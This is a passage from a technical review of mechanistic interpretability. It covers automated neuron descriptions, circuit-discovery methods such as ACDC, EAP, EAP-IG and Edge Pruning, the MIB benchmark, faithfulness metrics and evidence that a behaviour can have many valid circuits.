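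OpenAI's team had a causal score available from the start. Atkinson and Feucht describe it as replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how far the model's predictions move:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $n=s(x)$ means the neuron takes its simulated values, $n=\mu$ means it takes its average value, and $D$ measures how different two outputs are. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. The score took a lot of computation, and the correlation agreed with it reasonably well on the team's data, so the team mostly used the correlation.

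A later paper, titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and cited in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), raises a further doubt. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as a trained model's, a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

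### Missing answers and too many groups

Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary neuron or of a circuit that formed during ordinary training. The lack of ground truth for circuits, another common explanation for the focus on single components, therefore doesn't by itself explain it. OpenAI's pipeline grades neuron descriptions against activations, which are plentiful and easy to record. Circuit explanations have to be tested with interventions, and each new claim may need its own experiment.

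Researchers can also build test cases with known explanations for both single components and circuits, but for circuits they lacked an easy substitute for ground truth when the correct explanation was unknown. Sharkey and colleagues describe models made by compiling a known program into the weights, which gives a circuit with a known explanation. Atkinson and Feucht describe artificial neurons with known labels, used to test MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on image models. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions of those neurons to ones written by people.

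Researchers can examine single neurons one by one, but there are too many possible groups to examine them all. Mueller and colleagues note in their survey of units of analysis that $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible sets. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which form about $10^{1926}$ sets, not counting any that span two layers.

But few of those sets would do anything worth explaining, and researchers can find one that does without listing them all. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by tracing backwards from the output. Mueller and colleagues mention greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, and fast approximations that estimate every component's effect at once. The number of possible sets explains why there is no catalogue of all groups, but not why people so rarely generated automatic descriptions of the groups they had already found.

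### The case for starting with the parts

Apart from convenience, there is a serious argument that components have to be explained first, since an explanation of a circuit consists of statements about its parts. Olah and colleagues could interpret the car detector's weights only because they already knew which neurons responded to windows and wheels. Cunningham and colleagues say that reverse engineering a network requires splitting it into units that a researcher can analyse in isolation. Feldhus and Kopf, who want the field to move on to circuits, still call describing individual neurons and features a necessary first step.

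Grouping doesn't remove the need for understandable parts. Mueller and colleagues warn that combining polysemantic neurons can make interpretation harder, since each neuron has its own unrelated meanings. A good description of a single feature, by contrast, can be reused. Someone who has worked out that a feature responds to women's names can use that knowledge when studying any circuit that contains it.

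In 2024, EleutherAI ran the description pipeline on every feature in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in a small language model. The circuit helps classify short biographies. The pipeline worked for many of the early features, and the explainer identified ones that respond to pronouns or gendered names, but it failed towards the end of the circuit.

### What the activating text leaves out

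One of the late features fires on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, and the words before them have nothing in common. Llama, the model writing the descriptions, found no useful pattern until it also received the tokens the feature promotes, such as "she", "her" and "herself". The feature raises the chance of a female pronoun, and it fires wherever such a pronoun might come next.

Paulo and colleagues call these output features. Another one they found makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A full description of those inputs would have to reproduce whatever the model computed to predict that such a word was likely, which gets harder as the model gets more capable. The feature's effect on the output may still be easy to describe.

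A description of a component's inputs can also be accurate and still miss its role, as with the "x" detector in the model that computes fractions. OpenAI gave a similar example when it released the pipeline. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the same description could score 1 in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the stream, the token whose logit fell most was "s", as in "let's". Other features in the same model fire on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so "apostrophes" alone would barely distinguish them.

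An obvious fix is to show the explainer the tokens that a component promotes. EleutherAI tried this and saw no significant improvement in scores, but those scores measure only whether a description predicts the activating text, so they would barely reflect a better account of the component's effects. A bigger limitation is that the list of promoted tokens comes from multiplying the component's output direction by the matrix that produces the final logits, which captures its direct effect on the next token but omits its effects through later layers. In the indirect-object circuit, this would work for the name movers but miss the S-inhibition heads, which matter because they change where the name movers attend.

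Causes have the same problem in the other direction. A text that activates a feature shows which words came before it, but it doesn't show which earlier components passed the information along. Paulo and colleagues also used passages of only 32 tokens and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches. The choice of passages matters too: the strongest examples tend to produce descriptions that are too narrow, and examples from across the whole range of activation can produce ones that are too vague. (ADAG, a later system for describing groups of features, measures distant causes and effects directly.)

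Explaining each component more carefully fixes only some of this. *SAGE* (2025) presents an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on new text and revises them, because descriptions written in one pass often go untested. That should catch errors like "2000 and 2001", but the paper's stated goal is still to describe the input patterns that make the feature fire.

Huang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their audit, that single neurons were the wrong unit for explaining causes. They found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the way a description implied. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. That 20% is hundreds of neurons carrying the same information, so it isn't yet a circuit with a division of labour. The researchers put more hope in explanations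 of how groups of neurons act together, preferably written in something more precise than English. OpenAI had named the same goal when it released the neuron descriptions, saying it wanted to find and explain whole circuits automatically.

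## Searching for circuits automatically, 2023 to 2025

Wang and colleagues had spent much of their effort identifying which heads belonged to the indirect-object circuit, and other researchers soon automated this work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts that produce it and a metric; choosing how finely to divide the network; and running patching experiments until only the important connections are left. They automated the third step and left researchers to explain the resulting circuit.

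Their search works on the connections between components, or edges, rather than heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, almost three times as many as if only edges between whole components are counted.

### Removing edges one at a time

Their main algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done by hand:

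1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. At the output node, take one incoming edge. Replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted prompt, and keep all the edges removed so far corrupted too.
3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from the intact model's. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
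4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next node back, until only the inputs are left.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the circuit so far and $D$ for the divergence, ACDC removes edge $e$ if

$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, since that increase is less than $\tau$, but keeps an edge whose removal would raise it to 0.31.

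In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the handmade circuit. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. At these settings, what ACDC keeps is reliable, but it can miss much of a circuit.

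Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold to measure how well ACDC separates the edges of a known circuit from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on Greater-Than. When they replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric (a difference in logits or probabilities), the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. The choice of ablation also mattered. On two small models compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when ablated activations were replaced with zeros, but not when they were replaced with activations from other inputs.

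The handmade circuits are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues represented the indirect-object circuit with 1,041 edges because they linked every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds. Some of those edges may do nothing, and a method that correctly leaves them out gets a lower score.

One of ACDC's two known weaknesses is that it can miss heads that work against the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative name mover improves the score, so ACDC removes it. With KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only at a very low threshold, where it also kept 443 edges and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

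ACDC also misses redundant components. When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's answer but leaves out half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of each edge from gradients. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all activations together. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then works as follows:

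1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the outputs again, and do a backward pass from the logit difference.
3. For each edge, multiply the change in the activation by the gradient.
4. Rank the edges by the size of the result, ignoring its sign, and keep as many from the top as the circuit should have.

For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the logit difference $M$ is

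$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient at the input of $v$ in the clean run. As an invented example with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose an edge's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when the prompt is corrupted, and the gradient is 0.8. The estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by 1.2.

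On the recovery test, EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks, even though EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out, and the approximation is poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. A method can still rank edges usefully when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remained, and they recommended this combination.

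### When the gradient is zero

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. If the logit difference has levelled off at the clean value, the gradient there is 0, so EAP estimates an effect of −1.5 × 0 = 0. The edge then looks irrelevant, even if the logit difference would fall steeply once the activation moved further.

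Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for measuring which inputs matter to a network. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts' token vectors and averages the gradients:

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\right)$$

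Here $s$ is the clean prompt, $s'$ is the corrupted one, and $m$ is the number of blends. With $m = 3$, suppose the gradient is 0 at the clean prompt, 0.4 at a third of the way to the corrupted one, and 0.8 at two thirds. The average is 0.4, so the estimate becomes −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is 0, the minimum, so every gradient is 0 and plain EAP would score every edge 0.

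Hanna and colleagues used five blends and compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness instead of overlap with handmade circuits. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six. The gap was widest on the task where the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet … are". EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP left many heads without inputs. The other methods gave a high score to an edge this task needs, which runs from the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

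EAP-IG's scores correlate more closely with the true effects than EAP's do, and its 50 or so most important edges more often match those found by exact patching. However, its estimates of the effects aren't consistently more accurate. Exact patching clearly outperformed both methods on the indirect-object task, where its circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8 while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

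The same study gives a good reason to distrust overlap as a measure. The circuit for naming a capital city's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" … "gems") have 58% of their combined nodes in common. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference.

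EAP and EAP-IG are much faster than ACDC. ACDC needs at least one run per edge, while EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges there are, and EAP-IG needs a backward pass for each blend. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) timed the methods on one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large. ACDC took about five hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, while EAP and EAP-IG each took less than ten seconds.

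### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC tests edges in sequence, and EAP scores each edge as if it were the only one to change. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which adjusts all the edges together. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe it as turning the search into an optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, its mask, and passes on a mixture of its clean and corrupted activations:

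$$m_e\,z_u + (1-m_e)\,z'_u$$

The model's own weights stay fixed and training changes only the masks. In the general form that Mueller and colleagues give for methods of this kind, training minimises

$$D(G\,\|\,H_m) + \lambda\sum_e m_e$$

where $H_m$ is the model running with the masks. The first term keeps its predictions close to the original model's, and the second pushes masks towards 0, more strongly if $\lambda$ is large. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

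Because the masks change together, training can in principle account for edges that matter only in combination, but each circuit needs its own training run. Chen and colleagues report that optimisation-based methods tend to do better than searches that test one edge at a time, and that the best published results come from DiscoGP. DiscoGP also requires the subgraph to work with everything else set to zero (they call such a subgraph a sheaf).

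### A common benchmark

Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 small, and each paper picked its own tasks and measures. Mueller and colleagues released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in 2025 to try to fix this. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Entrants submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on prompts the entrants can't see.

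Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so a CMD of 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would get a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. If the faithfulness were 0.8 instead, the CPR would drop to 0.8 but the CMD would still be 0.2. The two metrics separate aims that researchers had both called faithfulness.

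The table gives CMD for some of the methods in the three settings where all of them ran. Lower is better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
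| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average on both scores. The version that blends activations, which is slower in deep models, did nearly as well on CMD. Scoring whole components did badly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges.

Surprisingly, exact patching performed best in GPT-2 small but did far worse than its approximations in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few prompts because it is so slow. They also note that it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. But the learned mask, which does evaluate edges together, didn't come first either.

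Small circuits have little effect on these scores. Circuits with under 5% of the edges make up only 5% of the range the integrals cover, and in GPT-2 small 5% is about 1,600 edges, more than in Conmy and colleagues' generous version of the whole indirect-object circuit. A method could therefore rank well on MIB without finding a circuit small enough for a person to understand.

A shared task later in 2025 invited other researchers to beat these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, received eight methods for finding circuits from three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. (A CPR above 2 means that the circuits, on average over all sizes, beat the full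 model's logit difference by more than a factor of two.)

Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. Its CMD scores were especially good, but it did poorly on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14. The last team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well on indirect objects in GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. Many results were missing, possibly because the teams ran short of computing power.

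### A circuit for a single prompt

All of these searches average over many prompts that test one skill, but someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has only one prompt. Wu and Barez looked for "query circuits", the edges behind a model's response to a single prompt. Except for the indirect-object task, their main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. They tested it on arithmetic, science questions and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. To corrupt an exam question, they kept the answer options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

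The usual faithfulness ratio broke down on MMLU. It divides by the gap between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and on these questions the gap can be tiny. In one case, with the score defined as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10:

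$$\frac{0.10-(-0.16)}{-0.04-(-0.16)} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.2$$

The circuit differs from the model by only 0.14, but measured by the ratio, it recovers more than twice the behaviour. In another case, the model scored 0.53 even on the corrupted prompt, possibly because it favours certain answer positions, and the ratio fell below −1.5. As the circuits grew, the ratio jumped around instead of settling towards 1, even when averaged over 152 questions. This problem had been mostly hidden in the indirect-object task because researchers had built its prompts to give a clear gap.

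Wu and Barez replaced the ratio with a score that measures only the distance from the full model and can't leave the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NDF} = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{F(M)-F(C)}{F(M)-F(M')}\right|,\;1\right)$$

$F(M)$ and $F(M')$ are the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $F(C)$ is the circuit's score. The circuit in the example gets 0 because its error of 0.14 is larger than the gap of 0.12. This makes averages usable, but on a question with a small gap, a small error still reduces the score to 0.

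Even with the better score, EAP-IG worked poorly when it had only one prompt. On astronomy questions it needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to beat a random choice of edges. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts usually reduces, and to the method ignoring combinations of edges. They noticed that a circuit found from a rewording of a prompt often worked on the original when the prompt's own circuit failed. So they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each exam question, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and kept the circuit that was most faithful on the original. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model, these circuits scored about 0.6 on MMLU. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to match that.

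Picking the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used for the final score can't fully explain the result, though it is bound to help. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

If each paraphrase of a prompt yielded a completely different circuit, it would be hard to say that any of them explained the answer. To check, Wu and Barez returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one averaged over 1,000 prompts, one from a randomly chosen prompt and five from its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them. More generally, 30 to 50% of the edges in a query circuit also appeared in the circuit for the whole task. This is well above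 chance, since two random sets of 500 edges would share about eight, but at least half of a typical query circuit still lies outside the task circuit. The "paraphrases" were other prompts from the same dataset, with different names and objects, so the test doesn't show how much a circuit changes when only the wording changes.

### From a list of edges to an explanation

A search returns a list of edges, perhaps with a score for each. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of any interpretation of the nodes the major downside of these methods. When researchers used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", they noticed an MLP layer at the word "is" because it had more incoming connections than any other node in the graph. They still had to look at where the heads attended and run path patching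 by hand to work out what the parts did.

A graph can also fail to show that a head does different jobs at different positions in the text. One head in the model that completes Python documentation does two such jobs. Researchers working by hand had spotted this, but ACDC's graph shows the head as a single node, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could infer the two jobs from it.

Wu and Barez got their descriptions by running sparse autoencoders on the activations inside their circuits. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off the gender-related features they found this way. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the most faithful of ten circuits and 0.23 with the least faithful. The more faithful circuit therefore led them to more useful features, but each description came from the autoencoder and covered only a single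 feature.

MIB's second track does test claims about what a model computes, but a person has to write the claim first. For addition, the claim is that the model carries the one. To test this, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method in the original benchmark, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer.

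## Whether a behaviour has one circuit, 2022 to 2026

Swapping in the carry from another sum tests a written claim about what the model computes. Two general methods for such tests existed by the end of 2022, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction. Both can reveal mistakes that a faithfulness score would miss.

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which relies on the fact that any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. Take the small model that reads letters and outputs the fraction so far that are "x". If its MLP layer only flags whether a letter is "x", its output at "c" should do just as well at "a". The test has four steps:

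1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph and match each node to a part of the model. Here the nodes are "flag each x", matched to the MLP layer, and "average the flags", matched to the attention head.
2. Take an input, such as "c x a". For each node, pick another input on which the node would have the same value if the hypothesis were right, and swap in the activation from there. The flag for "c" can come from any letter except "x", but the flag for "x" has to come from another "x".
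3. For parts of the model that the hypothesis leaves out, swap in activations from random inputs.
4. Run the model with all these swaps in place and compare its performance with the original.

The model should still output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If the layer also marked vowels and the head used those marks, swapping "c" for "a" would change the output and the hypothesis would fail. In the full version, researchers choose the swaps separately for every path from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical.

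Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, also uses swaps that should *change* the answer in a predictable way. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as the carry, and matches each variable to some of the model's activations. The researcher then gives a variable the value it has on another input, makes the matching swap in the model, and compares the algorithm's answer with the model's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two answers agree. A score of 1 strongly supports the algorithm, but a different algorithm could also score 1.

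### Scores that depend on the test

Most researchers relied on faithfulness instead, which is cheaper to measure. Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone measuring it has to make:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP layers, a head's separate inputs, neurons, features |
| What to ablate | Components, edges, whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from another prompt, noise |
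| Positions | Every token, or only certain ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a clean run, or restore it to a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier papers, no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect-object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

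These choices change what the circuit has to compute. Averages and values from other prompts supply whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. With zeros, the circuit has to compute that too.

Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each circuit twice, once with only the selected edges intact and once with every outgoing edge of the selected components intact. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

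The choice of replacement value can matter as much. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affect its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions did almost nothing, because the neurons have nearly the same values on every question. The usual comparison with random neurons shows that the model needs the selected neurons, but not whether they carry information about a particular city, and there is no evidence that they do.

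### Testing published circuits

A faithfulness score also needs a standard for what counts as good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower. With $C$ for the circuit, $M$ for the model, $s$ for the score and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance, the hypothesis is $\left|P(s(C) > s(M)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$.
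- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. Nobody knows in advance which edges are useless, so the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of which came from models compiled from known programs.

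| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict because it measures only how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse on every prompt therefore fails badly. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits from trained models are still far from random subnetworks. The minimality failures are harder to excuse, because in two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

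### Every explanation of a tiny network

Testing one circuit can't show whether another would work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

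The researchers tried two strategies. In one, called "where-then-what", they found a circuit and then interpreted it, as Wang and colleagues did. They ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

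"What-then-where" means starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the activations, as in the carrying test. They tried two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two conflicting explanations both had placements in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 placements in all. In the first explanation, the network computes whether at least one input is 1, while in the second it never does.

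As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further.

These results are somewhat less alarming because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But neither point explains why two different algorithms both pass. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

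### Explanations of untrained networks

An explanation can even pass tests when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results in AI research, where several methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Exhaustive searches have found circuits in random toy networks, and Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

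The proposed remedy is to run the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and see how often it does as well as it did on the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

If none of the 20 copies matches the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one matches, $\hat{p}$ is 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model, because the words in a review carry much of the information about its sentiment, and randomised layers preserve a good deal of it. The paper doesn't run this experiment on circuits.

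This control screens out explanations that would fit almost any network. It can't be used to choose between several explanations that all fit a trained network, as happened with the XOR network. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

### Two indirect-object circuits with little in common

Ordinary search methods don't produce such a set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that averaging edge scores over a dataset can return only one circuit, and that the procedure doesn't check whether the model handles all the examples in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore deliberately searched for alternatives.

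They looked for sheaves, which must produce the behaviour alone, with all other edges set to zero. Ordinary circuit tests often fill those edges with activations from another prompt, and these activations can still contain useful information.

DiscoGP, the method they built on, learns a mask over the edges, much as Edge Pruning does. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the edge is to stay. To find a second sheaf, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from the first, and called the result overlap-aware sheaf repulsion. Training minimises

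$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{\lambda_3}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The first term is low when the sheaf does the task well, the second when the sheaf has few edges, and the third when the rest of the model can't do the task. The last term is the new penalty, where $R$ is the set of edges already used and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term.

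One sheaf found for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small had 1,158 edges, and another had 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, which test grammar or Python documentation, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11%.

An overlap of 96 edges is small, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random starting point overlapped by 18.5%. The sheaves also share many components, since 64.2% of the heads and MLP layers that appear in either one appear in both. So the sheaves mostly connect the same components in different ways, and Chen and colleagues take these connections to define the mechanism.

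It is also unclear how independent the two sheaves are. The second sheaf does not take over when the first is removed from the model. Accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below guessing, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or the other remaining edges interfere.

### Twenty sheaves and three edges

Next, they repeated the search until they had 20 sheaves, penalising the reuse of edges. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together, the sheaves used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. The numbers were similar with different random starting points and no penalty, with 6,560 different edges in total and 20 common to all the sheaves.

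Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against a common core, because the shared part keeps shrinking as they add sheaves. But adding sheaves can never enlarge the set of edges they all share. If the sheaves were random selections of this size, we wouldn't expect even one edge to appear in all 20. Eleven edges do, which is far too many to be a coincidence, especially since the search was avoiding them.

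Those 11 edges also work alone, with over 90% accuracy. The researchers searched them for the smallest subset that still worked and found a sheaf with three edges and 86.7% accuracy:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer
2. from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, which determines what the head copies
3. from head 10.7 to the output

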